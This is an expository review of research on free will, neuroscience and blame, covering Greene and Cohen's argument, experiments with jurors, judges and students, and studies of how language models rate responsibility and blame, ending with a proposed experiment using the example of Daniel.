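Greene and Cohen agree with Morse that neuroscience "changes nothing" in legal doctrine, because it gives no reason to think that most people are irrational. But they think that the law needs to match the public's sense of justice and that the public cares about something deeper than rationality. When people ask "Was it him, or was it his brain?", they imagine a self that is separate from the brain and free of physical causes. Greene and Cohen see what Morse calls the psycholegal error as a sign of this intuition.

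Even some experts think of a person as separate from their brain. Greene and Cohen quote a specialist in criminal behavior who compares the person to a composer and the brain to an orchestra, either of which could be at fault for a bad performance. Greene and Cohen reply that there is no composer apart from the orchestra, because the brain does both jobs.

Greene and Cohen test the intuition with an invented criminal, Mr Puppet, who murdered someone during a drug deal. A scientist chose all his genes and scripted every important event in his life so that he would turn out exactly as he did. The scientist testifies that his plans work for 95% of the people he designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so a court would convict him, but Greene and Cohen expect readers to pity him more than they condemn him. They then argue, much as Pereboom does with his four cases, that Mr Puppet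 is no different from anyone else.

Philosophers have made similar arguments for centuries without persuading many people. Greene and Cohen think a demonstration would do better. They imagine a scanner that films your brain while you choose between soup and salad. Software marks the neurons that favor soup in red and those that favor salad in blue, and you can slow the film down to find the moment when the blue ones outweigh the red. Greene and Cohen call the brain a "transparent bottleneck" because every influence on behavior passes through it, and scientists may soon be able to watch. They predict that jurors who had grown up with such films would see no point in asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage truly deserved his punishment. The jurors would still punish him, but only to prevent crime.

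Fileva and Tresan (2015), in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, also hope that retribution will disappear, but they reject Greene and Cohen's argument. They say it begs the question to assume that genes and surroundings could control Mr Puppet completely, because someone who believes in free will would insist that he could have departed from the plan. Greene and Cohen allow for a 5% failure rate but seem to attribute the failures to the scientist's mistakes. If retribution fades, Fileva and Tresan expect it to be because compassion for prisoners has grown. They compare this with the decline of racism, which they don't attribute to discoveries about the biology of race.

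Pardo argues that if brain research changed the law in this way, it would be because people drew unwarranted inferences that they should resist. He may be right, but people often draw unwarranted inferences, so Greene and Cohen's forecast could still come true. They call it an empirical prediction that may or may not hold.

### Abstract questions and particular crimes

In the experiment closest to Daniel's case, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2005) asked people to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on January 26, 2195, and he does. Although the machine is never wrong, 83% of the participants said that Jeremy was blameworthy. In two other stories about a deterministic world, most people also held the person responsible.

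In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) suspected that stories like this one make people angry, and that the anger overrides what they believe about responsibility in general. They asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including each decision, so every decision has to happen as it does. Universe B is the same except that human decisions don't have to happen as they do. More than 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B. Nichols and Knobe then asked different students different questions about Universe A.

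| Question about Universe A | Students who said yes |
|---|---|
| Can anyone be fully morally responsible for their actions? | 14% |
| Is Bill, who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, fully responsible? | 72% |
| Could Bill be fully responsible if he stabs his family to death for the same reason? | 50% |
| Could a man who rapes a stranger, as he has often done before, be fully responsible? | 64% |
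| Could a man who cheats on his taxes, as he has often done before, be fully responsible? | 23% |

The last two questions both concern a particular man and a particular act, so a difference in abstractness can't explain the difference between them. When Nichols and Knobe set the same two cases in Universe B, most students said that either man could be fully responsible.

Nichols and Knobe don't consider the matter settled, but they lean toward the view that strong emotion distorts judgment and that the calmer answers show what people really believe. They also take seriously the opposite view, which is close to Strawson's. Emotion may be part of how people competently judge responsibility, since people whose emotions are impaired by illness often give bizarre answers to moral questions. If so, the students were more reliable when thinking about Bill than when thinking about universes.

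Either way, answers to the abstract question are a poor guide to how jurors will judge, because jurors have a particular defendant and victim in front of them. Even singling out an offender by number can make people punish more harshly. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment in which players could penalize someone who had failed to cooperate in a game. Those who had already drawn the offender's number from an envelope chose harsher penalties and reported more anger than those who chose before drawing, even though the number told them nothing about who the offender was.

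### Bypassing

Nahmias explains the answers about Universe A differently. He thinks that when people read that earlier events "completely cause" a decision, many take this to mean that the person's own beliefs, desires and reasoning make no difference. He calls this idea bypassing, and determinism doesn't imply it. Even if Daniel's past determined his anger, his anger still helped cause the posts.

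Compatibilists would also excuse people whose reasons had no effect on what they did, such as the driver who had a seizure. So someone who assumes bypassing, and excuses everyone in Universe A for that reason, isn't disagreeing with compatibilists.

Nahmias and his colleagues described two determined worlds to participants. In one, brain processes determine everything people do, while in the other, people's thoughts, desires and plans do. *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* (Blakey, Askelund et al., 2017) reports that 38% of participants with an opinion thought people had free will in the first world, compared with 85% in the second. Determinism can't explain the difference, because both worlds were equally determined.

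This result poses a problem for Greene and Cohen's argument. Their film of a brain choosing lunch shows blue neurons outnumbering red ones, but not the person's wish to eat less salt. If the film made people stop blaming each other, that might only be because they had forgotten that the neurons were doing the person's thinking. That would be the kind of unwarranted inference Pardo has in mind.

But bypassing may not be the full explanation. Felipe De Brigard and colleagues, quoted in Blakey and Kremsmayer's *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* (2018), suggest that some participants may believe a person's conscious thoughts affect what happens and still feel that the person has been left out. These participants would be picturing something like the composer behind the orchestra, as Greene and Cohen suppose.

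In 2014 Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter published experiments about a future brain scanner that perfectly predicts a woman's every decision. Most participants still thought she acted of her own free will and was responsible for her actions. They were much less willing to say so when scientists could also use the technology to change her decisions. People seem to think that manipulation, unlike perfect prediction, threatens free will and responsibility. This fits the common reaction to Professor Plum in Case 1, where scientists press a button to make him selfish.

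How responsible people hold someone who was manipulated also depends on what that person wanted. Nichols and Knobe describe a study in which kidnappers give a man a drug that makes him unable to disobey, then order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along, though they didn't hold him very responsible in either case.

### Brain chemistry and child abuse

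In *Idea Technology and Ideology*, Schwartz (2021) describes a 2005 study he carried out with John Monterosso and Edward Royzman. They wrote stories about people who had harmed themselves or others, sometimes violently. Some stories included a fact about the person's brain, such as a chemical imbalance, and others included a painful history, such as severe childhood abuse. The researchers also varied how strongly each factor was linked to the behavior.

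Participants excused an offender more for a brain abnormality only weakly linked to violence than for childhood abuse strongly linked to it. They tended to see behavior that came from the brain as "automatic" and unrelated to the person's character. They often sympathized with the abused offender and sometimes blamed him considerably less, but most thought he could still have decided at the last moment not to be violent.

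Schwartz thinks participants should have asked whether 10%, 50% or 80% of people affected by a cause become violent, instead of whether the cause was biological or psychological. His question is better, because a cause isn't a stronger excuse just because it is in the brain. But a strong link between a cause and violence may reflect a strong motive instead of an incapacity, as with the pile-on in Daniel's case.

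The study also compared two quite different causes, so people may have been reacting to more than the word "brain". Blakey and Kremsmayer kept the facts the same and changed only the wording. They asked 759 people, recruited online and from schools in Vienna, to act as jurors and sentence a man who had attacked his neighbor with a hammer. The neighbor's lawnmower had thrown a stone that cracked the man's window, and the man had found flirtatious messages from the neighbor on his girlfriend's phone. A control group heard nothing about the man's self-control. The others heard testimony that he normally used either an average amount of self-control or half that amount. The testimony attributed this either to the man himself or to the frontal lobes of his brain.

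When the testimony attributed his low self-control to his frontal lobes, people were less inclined to say that it was his own fault, with average agreement falling from 3.23 to 2.50 on a six-point scale. But they blamed him just as much for the attack, and the average sentence was between 8.3 and 8.6 years in all four groups that heard about his self-control. The brain wording also made people slightly more likely to think he had really wanted to attack his neighbor.

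These participants distinguished between having a bad temper and acting on it. A compatibilist could approve of that distinction, since even an impulsive man might have been able to put down the hammer. The result is also evidence against Greene and Cohen, but not strong evidence, because the testimony explained only how the man normally behaved and didn't show the jurors what his brain was doing when he picked up the hammer.

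### Why the brain does not always excuse

Fernandez-Duque and Schwartz (2016), in *Common Sense Beliefs about the Central Self, Moral Character, and the Brain*, asked 172 Americans to compare their core self, meaning who they truly are, with more superficial things about them. On average, people thought their core self depended more on the brain, was harder to change by willpower, and reflected more of their moral character. These results conflict with Greene and Cohen's assumption that people think of the real person as separate from the brain. If people did think that way, they should always count a fault in the brain in the person's favor.

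In a second study, 210 people rated 18 traits, such as kindness and humor. They again thought that the traits closest to a person's core depended more on the brain, but they did not think these traits mattered more morally. People can therefore take a fact about an offender's brain as a sign of what he is really like as easily as they can take it as a sign that something else controlled his behavior.

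An unpublished experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, which Blakey and Kremsmayer summarize, shows how this can increase blame. Participants read that an offender was very likely to offend again. The prediction was based on information about his brain in one version and on psychological or statistical information in the others. Participants who read the brain version blamed him more, wanted to punish him more, and were more likely to think his behavior reflected his true values.

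Information about the brain can also reduce blame. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment about Robert Harris, the Californian murderer whose childhood Watson wrote about. Some participants read an invented report that a traumatic birth had damaged Harris's brain. They blamed him less than a control group did, because they thought he had been less free to act otherwise. Nadelhoffer's participants, by contrast, learned only that an offender was likely to keep offending.

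Learning about someone's bad childhood can also reduce blame. In a study by Gill and Cerce, discussed in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026), people who read about an office bully's difficult past concluded that he had had less control over the kind of person he became, and they wanted to punish him less. A description of Daniel's childhood might have a similar effect on readers who have never met him or his manager.

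### Genes

Genes are a useful test because people often see them as both beyond a person's control and part of who that person is. Lynch, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *How information about perpetrators’ nature and nurture influences assessments of their character*, told 167 American adults about a baby whom a hospital accidentally gave to the wrong parents. The birth parents had "something in their blood and brain" that made them very nice, very mean or ordinary. The home where the child grew up was good, bad or neutral. Later the child threw rocks at other children on a playground.

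Participants who read about mean birth parents thought the child was less able to choose to be nice and had a stronger desire to hurt the others. Neither the birth parents nor the home made a clear difference to how much punishment participants recommended. Two further studies, one about a disgusting but harmless act and one in which the harm depended on luck, also found no effect on punishment.

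The offender was a child and the punishments were things such as a time-out or losing some toys, so the results may not apply to adults who commit crimes. The first study was also too small to detect a slight effect reliably. But the beliefs that changed would have opposite effects on punishment, since having less choice is a reason for leniency and wanting to hurt people is a reason for severity.

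People may also reject a genetic explanation. In six studies published in 2019, Matthew Lebowitz, Kathryn Tabb and Paul Appelbaum described someone who behaved well or badly and asked how far genes were responsible. Participants consistently gave genes a smaller role in bad behavior than in good behavior, even when the researchers had told them that genes were a cause. The researchers' analysis suggests that people resist genetic explanations of bad behavior because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible, so blame may also affect which explanations people believe.

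### Explanations that make an offender seem dangerous

An explanation can lower blame without shortening a sentence, because people expect more crime from an offender when the cause of his behavior seems lasting. Blakey and Kremsmayer describe experiments by Cheung and Heine, who explained a man's violent reactions to provocation by either his genes or his environment. The genetic explanation made people think he had less conscious control, which was associated with shorter sentences. It also made them think he was more likely to offend again, which was associated with longer ones. The two effects canceled out in the first studies, but in a third study, which measured sentences more precisely, the genetic explanation reduced both how responsible people thought he was and how much they punished him.

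The participants who sentenced the man with the hammer also considered how dangerous he was. Those who heard that his frontal lobes made him impulsive thought he was less able to stop himself from attacking than the control group did. They also thought he was more likely to reoffend, rating the likelihood 4.59 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.10 in the control group. People who heard about his impulsiveness in ordinary words were about equally worried, so the reference to his brain probably didn't cause the alarm. The worry seems to depend on whether the explanation describes a lasting trait.

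When the same man normally had good self-control, people thought the attack was more his own free choice. They also thought he was less likely to do it again and easier to reform. They gave him about the same sentence as the impulsive man, perhaps because these judgments offset each other.

The type of sentence participants can choose may also matter. In *A jury of scientists*, Thomaidou and Berryessa (2022) asked 160 university graduates about young men who had badly injured a delivery driver while trying to rob him. Everyone first read about an offender whose background was not explained, then about one who had either a gene variant linked to aggression or brain damage from a motorcycle accident. Participants rated the second offender as less free and less responsible than the first, but more dangerous.

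Participants still chose lighter sentences for the men with the gene variant or brain damage. Only 9% wanted treatment without punishment for the man whose behavior was unexplained, compared with 42% for the man with the gene variant and 45% for the man with brain damage. Treatment was one of the options, so participants could respond to the danger without asking for a long prison term. However, the unexplained case always came first, so some of the change could be due to the order. In the main statistical model, which already accounted for how free each offender seemed, there was a clear reduction in sentences only for the gene variant.

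### Judges and science graduates

Blakey and colleagues report that biological explanations have led real judges to be more lenient, and cite a 2012 study by Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery in which 181 US state judges sentenced a fictional man for a serious assault. All the judges read that he was a psychopath, and half also read expert testimony about the biological causes of his condition. Those who read the testimony gave him an average of 12.8 years, about 8% less than the 13.9 years the others gave.

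The judges said they normally gave about nine years for this kind of crime. The comparison is rough because this case may have been worse than most, but it suggests that the diagnosis lengthened the sentence and that the biological explanation reversed only part of the increase. Thomaidou and Berryessa also mention an earlier study by Berryessa in which judges' prejudices about genetic disorders made them favor more severe punishment.

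Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2020) tested a more general explanation. They had 87 professional judges each read a text, and some of the judges got one arguing that free will doesn't exist. Those judges believed less in free will afterward, but they didn't recommend shorter sentences.

The two results are compatible. Aspinwall's judges learned something about one offender that might distinguish him from others, while Genschow's judges read an argument that applied to everybody and so gave them no reason to treat one defendant better than another. Genschow's judges may also have been trained to apply the law whatever they think about free will. With only 87 judges, though, Genschow's experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 8%.

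A scientific education might change people more than a short text can. About half of the graduates in Thomaidou and Berryessa's study had studied medicine, psychology, neuroscience or a related subject. These graduates chose lighter sentences overall, even for the man whose behavior nobody had explained. But the explanations did not clearly affect their sentences more than those of the other graduates.

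This result might support Greene and Cohen's argument, since someone who has spent years studying the causes of behavior may assume that every offender's behavior has causes, whether or not a lawyer mentions them. But the science graduates chose their subjects, and people who are already lenient may be more likely to study psychology. The researchers also recruited participants through social media and their own university contacts, and 83% of them were women, so the sample doesn't represent graduates in general.

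### Arguments against free will

Azim Shariff and colleagues published the best-known support for Greene and Cohen's forecast in 2014. In one experiment, some students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion. They recommended about five years in prison for a fictional killer, half as long as students who had read a neutral passage. In the team's other studies, reading articles about neuroscience or taking a university course on it also made students less retributive. Walton and colleagues point out that people became less eager to make offenders suffer, but not necessarily less willing to punish them to deter crime.

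The effect has been hard to replicate. Blakey and Kremsmayer report that, in four studies, Andrew Monroe and colleagues weakened participants' belief in free will but found no change in their moral judgments, including how much they blamed and punished people.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. According to the preprint, more than 26,000 people took part. Messages against free will weakened the belief slightly, by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores have the usual bell-shaped distribution, about 61% of people who received such a message would score below the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

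The researchers found no good evidence that these messages affect behavior or other attitudes. They analyzed cheating, conformity and punishment separately, though only three studies, with nine experiments in total, had measured punishment.

These results count against the claim that reading a page of Crick makes people much less punitive. But Greene and Cohen's prediction is about people who have watched decisions being made in the brain since childhood. The experiments can't show what people would do if they stopped believing in free will, because most participants still believed in it after reading the messages. Most of the messages also don't explain a particular crime.

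Surveys can compare people whose beliefs about free will differ more than an experiment could make them differ. Walton and colleagues surveyed 8,917 people in 44 countries about ten everyday wrongs, such as denting a parked car and driving off without leaving a note. People who believed more strongly in free will thought the wrongdoers deserved more punishment, but the link was weak. Within a country, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger rated the deserved punishment only 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The importance of religion in a person's life was a better predictor, at 0.18 points. Countries with a stronger average belief in free will did not clearly support the death penalty more.

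A second study from 2026, *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, asked people in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom about a healthcare worker who had committed a serious crime against an elderly person. Those who believed more strongly in free will wanted a more severe sentence, but this belief explained only a modest part of the differences in how severe a sentence people wanted.

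Neither survey shows whether belief in free will makes people more punitive. The desire to punish could instead encourage the belief, because people who want to punish wrongdoers may find it convenient to think the wrongdoers acted freely. If the belief does make people more punitive, the results suggest that losing it would make them somewhat more lenient but would leave most of their desire to punish.

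### Explanations from an AI system

Participants in these experiments got the explanation from a story, an expert witness or a scientific text. None were told that an AI system had explained a real person's behavior. The experiments with the supercomputer and the brain scanner come closest, and they suggest that accuracy alone will not reduce blame much. If most people blame Jeremy Hall for a robbery that a machine predicted with certainty before he was born, a 90% forecast is unlikely to make them excuse Daniel.

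The wording of the explanation could matter more. A system might say that stress hormones and an overactive amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, produced the threats. It might instead say that Daniel was exhausted, felt humiliated and wanted to frighten his manager. Both accounts could be true, but the first leaves out his reasons, so readers may assume they played no part. A list of risk factors can mislead in the same way. To avoid misleading people, a system would include what Daniel was trying to do and whether he knew it was wrong.

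The system also has to choose between emphasizing lasting causes and temporary ones. If it emphasizes the abuse, some readers may blame Daniel less, but others may conclude that he will always be dangerous. If it emphasizes the bad week and his earlier restraint, he will probably seem safer and easier to reform, but he may also seem more to blame, as the normally self-controlled man with the hammer did. A risk score adds to the problem because it gives the likelihood that he will do it again but not the reason. If the score appears to come from his brain or his character, Nadelhoffer's results suggest that it might increase blame.

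Readers would also be freer to disbelieve the explanation. Blakey and Kremsmayer told their participants to assume that all the evidence was true, and said that the tests of self-control were 99% accurate. A chatbot's users would get no such instruction. If people resist explanations that seem to excuse wrongdoers, as Lebowitz's studies suggest, the manager may dismiss an account of Daniel's childhood that a stranger would accept. Daniel, however, might accept a weak explanation because it excuses him.

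Repeated exposure to explanations could also matter. Participants in most of these experiments read one explanation and answered questions a few minutes later. People who use AI systems every day might read thousands of explanations of their own and other people's behavior over many years, which would be much closer to the childhood full of brain films that Greene and Cohen imagine. The best available comparison is with the science graduates, who were more lenient but still chose to punish.

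The scanner experiments suggest that explaining a decision by outside interference probably would reduce blame. Participants accepted that a machine could predict the woman's decisions, but they were much less willing to hold her responsible once scientists could use it to change them. A platform's systems can both predict and change users' decisions. If people learned that the forum's ranking system had kept the pile-on in front of Daniel, as in the earlier example about complicity, many would probably blame him less, even if the pile-on was no worse than one that other users had kept going by themselves.

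## How language models assign responsibility and blame

People who read an AI system's explanation of Daniel can decide for themselves how much he is to blame, but many will ask the system, and then its judgment matters. Researchers have compared AI systems' judgments of blame with people's in thousands of cases, but very few of those cases involve the kind of explanation that makes Daniel's case hard.

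### Comparing models with two psychologists

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues put 7,639 questions to 32 models. Most questions concern invented accidents and mishaps, and the rest concern real quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one invented story, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows but picks that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates the general's responsibility as high, medium, low or none, and then rates his blame on the same scale.

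Two social psychologists independently answered the original 8,800 questions. The researchers kept the 86.8% on which the two psychologists agreed, treated their shared answers as correct, and dropped the questions on which they disagreed.

The researchers also recorded five facts about each person, which psychologists call dimensions of attribution:

- **Intention:** the person acted deliberately, whether or not they wanted the harm.
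- **Voluntariness:** nobody forced, ordered or strongly pressured them.
- **Foreknowledge:** they knew the harm might follow, or should have known.
- **Controllability:** they had the means, skill and opportunity to prevent it.
- **Obligation:** they had a duty to prevent it.

Grok-4.3 did best overall, matching the psychologists on 58% of the questions. The table shows how often some of the models matched them, averaged over four wordings of the request.

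| Model | Parameters | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | Undisclosed | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-5-nano | Undisclosed | 51% | 47% |
| GPT-oss | 120 billion | 54% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 52% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 50% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 38% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 43% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 27% |

The 32 models averaged only 43% on responsibility and 40% on blame. A program that always answered "high" would score 43% on responsibility and 32% on blame.

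Larger models generally did better, but models of the same size also differed. A version of Qwen3 scored 48% on responsibility, ten points higher than the same-sized Llama, the smaller of the two in the table. Several of the commercial models were small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models.

Some of the disagreement is only about where "medium" ends and "high" begins. When a story involved several people, the better models usually ranked them by blame in roughly the same order as the psychologists did. Grok-4.3's ranking had an average correlation of 0.70 with the psychologists' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

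Many models were worst at matching the psychologists' judgments of blame when someone might have an excuse. GPT-5-mini matched them 60% of the time when the person knew or should have known what would happen, and only 36% of the time otherwise. Most other models had a gap in the same direction, though Grok-4.3 had almost none. The two groups of stories also differ in other ways, and the figures don't show whether the models blamed people who didn't know what would happen too much or too little.

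Models may struggle partly because they have to work out from a story what someone knew and intended. The researchers wrote a simple rule that calculates blame from the five dimensions and gave it the correct value of each. It scored 47%, higher than the average model, which had to infer those values from the story. Telling the models to consider the five dimensions raised their average score only slightly, from 40.5% to 41.9%. Asking them to reason step by step, without mentioning the dimensions, raised it to 43.1%.

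### Changing a model's judgment from the inside

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers before producing each new word. Yu and colleagues recorded these numbers in five small open models, just before each model answered. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the numbers alone whether the person in the story had, for example, acted intentionally. They tested the probes for the invented stories on kinds of story they had not been trained on.

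In the Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the probes for intention and obligation were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the smallest models.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Each probe identifies a direction in which the numbers tend to move when, for example, the person acted intentionally. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers pushed the numbers in that direction just before the answer to see whether the model would blame the person more, and in the opposite direction to see whether it would blame the person less. For comparison, they made equally large pushes in a random direction and in a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. A dimension passed only if the answers moved as predicted on clearly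 more than half of the questions, compared both with the unedited model and with each of the comparison pushes.

Intention and obligation passed in all five models when the researchers edited layers 60% or 80% of the way through. Voluntariness also passed in every model, but only at some layers. Foreknowledge affected judgments of both responsibility and blame in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often.

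This is good evidence that blame in these small models depends partly on whether someone acted deliberately and had a duty to prevent the harm, as it does in people. It is weaker evidence about how the models reach a judgment, because the researchers edited the numbers at the last moment. Editing them before the model began reasoning had less consistent effects.

The five dimensions don't include reasons-responsiveness, the capacity that matters most to many compatibilists. Controllability comes closest, but here it means being practically able to prevent the harm and doesn't cover self-control. Daniel would probably count as having all five, whether or not he had slept well and had a happy childhood. A perfect score on this test therefore wouldn't show how a model would treat an explanation of his behavior.

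### Responsibility and the kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested whether models act on their judgments of responsibility. The stories they used, taken from an earlier study of people, describe two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, and Patient A did not. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

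In one set of stories, the hospital gives the kidney to Patient A instead of Patient B because of Patient B's habit. On a five-point scale, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. The models' ratings were slightly lower than people's for the illness (3.76 against 3.94) and for missing out on the kidney (3.37 against 3.56). If Patient B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, both models and people held him much less responsible for missing out, but hardly less responsible for the habit.

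In another set of stories, Patient B has stopped and has the same medical prospects as Patient A, and the participant must decide who gets the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest chose to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of cases. Models using extended reasoning chose Patient A in 9.4% of cases, and the other models did so in 24.7%. Llama 4 Scout, however, nearly always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to Patient B about a fifth of the time.

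The models also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). In a further test, five models explained their choices. When a model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random, it acknowledged his responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment in 97% of cases. This figure is approximate because it comes from a keyword search, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice.

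The size of the gap depends partly on the format. The models normally answered many questions about many patients in one conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, still far above the human figure. A user who asks a single question may therefore get a different answer from one who has already discussed responsibility and fairness at length.

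The models' choices don't show whether they accept or reject desert. Someone who thinks that criminals deserve punishment can still think that hospitals should ignore patients' past conduct, and a hard incompatibilist would also object to giving Patient A the kidney on the grounds that Patient B deserves to lose it. These patients mainly harmed themselves, so the study also doesn't show how models would treat someone who, like Daniel, frightened another person.

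### Fault, knowledge and extended reasoning

People and the models disagreed more when the question used the word "fault" than when it used "responsible". When asked whether it would be Patient B's own fault if he didn't get the kidney, people gave an average of 4.84 on the seven-point scale and the models gave 2.90. The manager may get a firmer answer from a chatbot if he asks whether Daniel was responsible for the threats than if he asks whether they were Daniel's fault.

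Some of that difference comes from stories in which Patient B didn't know that his habit could damage his kidneys. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether he knew this. The table shows the models' average ratings when he knew, and when he didn't know and couldn't easily have found out.

| Statement | He knew | He could not easily have known |
|---|---|---|
| He was responsible for the habit. | 6.38 | 3.87 |
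| He was responsible for the kidney failure. | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing out on the kidney would be his own fault. | 3.82 | 1.45 |

People's average ratings hardly changed between versions, and the largest difference between any two was 0.61 points, for fault. The models' rating for fault was below the midpoint of the scale even when Patient B knew the risk, so his ignorance explains only part of their low ratings for fault.

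The models judged a patient who had been wrongly told that the habit was safe much like one who could not have known the risk. Whether a person or an AI system had told him made little difference. They judged a patient who didn't know but could easily have found out almost as if he had known, which resembles the legal rule that people can be at fault for not noticing an obvious risk.

With extended reasoning, a model writes out its thinking before it answers. In the seven models tested both with and without it, extended reasoning raised ratings of responsibility for the illness by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, and for missing out on the kidney by 0.56. The share of random choices also rose, from 81.5% to 88%. The researchers conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judgment and consequence. But most of the change in choices came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.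 The other five chose Patient A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so their choices had little room to change.

### What models say about free will

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave a range of models the 2020 survey in which most philosophers favored compatibilism. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn hesitates to call their answers beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their answers when users pressure them.

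The most direct evidence of how language models answer questions about free will is informal. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, hosted by an AI company, six models voted on whether people have free will. Five, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the compatibilist option. Grok 4.1 Fast disagreed, apparently on libertarian grounds.

Six votes are weak evidence, especially since the models could read each other's arguments. Sonar Pro supported its vote partly by calling compatibilism the dominant view among philosophers, so it may have been reporting a majority opinion as its own. A question's wording can also make a vote misleading. One question on the same site asked both whether there is free will and whether the model has it. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted "No" and explained that it has no free will itself, but a user who saw only the vote might think it denied free will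 to everyone.

No study seems to have tested whether a model's answer about free will predicts how much it blames people. If nearly all models give the compatibilist answer, that answer can't explain why some blame more than others. Compatibilism also doesn't determine how much Daniel should be blamed. Even among people, whose views differ more, belief in free will only weakly predicts how much punishment they think a wrongdoer deserves.

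### An experiment that would fill the gap

There also appears to be no published test of how much a model's blame changes when it is given a deterministic, genetic or neurological explanation of a wrong. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) is about whether the models themselves have free will.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) varied whether a harm was inevitable. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which deprives the neighborhood of it for a while. In another version, the city would have closed the park anyway. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 all tended to rate such acts as more acceptable, and the harm as less intentional, when the harm would have happened anyway. But only the harm was inevitable in these stories. Noor could still have refused to take part, whereas in a deterministic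 world her decision would be fixed too.

A direct test could tell models about Daniel's threats and add a different statement in each version.

| Statement added to the story | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Daniel grew up near the coast. | Provides a baseline, because the fact is irrelevant |
| The past and the laws of nature fixed his decision, including his reasons for it. | Tests determinism without suggesting that his reasons had no effect |
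| He has a gene variant linked to aggression, but normal self-control. | Tests a biological cause that leaves his capacities intact |
| His frontal lobes give him half the usual self-control. | Tests a reduced capacity in the language of neuroscience |
| He has half the usual self-control. | Tests the same reduction in ordinary language |
| He typed the posts while sleepwalking. | Checks that the model recognizes a clear excuse |

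Each version would need its own conversation, since earlier questions affected the answers about the kidney. The researchers would also need many new stories about other people, because the well-known ones may be in the models' training data. They should ask separately how responsible Daniel is, whether he deserves to suffer, how long a ban he should get and how likely he is to do it again, because an explanation can reduce blame while increasing fear. A group of people should answer the same questions for comparison.

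If a model judges as most compatibilists do, it will blame Daniel less when he has less self-control, by the same amount in either wording, and it won't blame him at all when he was asleep. It won't blame him less because of the gene variant. Doing so would be what Morse calls the psycholegal error. A model that follows hard incompatibilism will judge that Daniel doesn't deserve to suffer in any version, including the one about the coast.

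Asking each model about free will in a separate conversation would show whether its stated view predicts any of this. In open models, probes could also help explain a result. Suppose the sentence about frontal lobes lowered blame more than the ordinary wording did, and also weakened the internal signal for intention. The model would seem to be treating a fact about Daniel's brain as evidence that he didn't mean to do it, a mistake much like bypassing.

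### Agreement with people as a standard

Both of the large 2026 studies compare models with people, but a high score does not necessarily show good judgment, because agreement depends on how it is measured. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard, in which two older models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did. One used only nine different scores for all 60 situations, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. A system like this could rank offenders in the same order as people do and still judge nearly all of them too harshly.

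How well models match human judgment also depends on which people they have to match. Two psychologists supplied the answers to the 7,639 questions, and Yu and colleagues say these answers are neither a population consensus nor the only correct moral verdict. The people in the kidney study were mostly Western and educated, and nearly a third of them didn't choose Patient A. A model that always sided with the majority would agree with most of them but misrepresent the views of the group as a whole.

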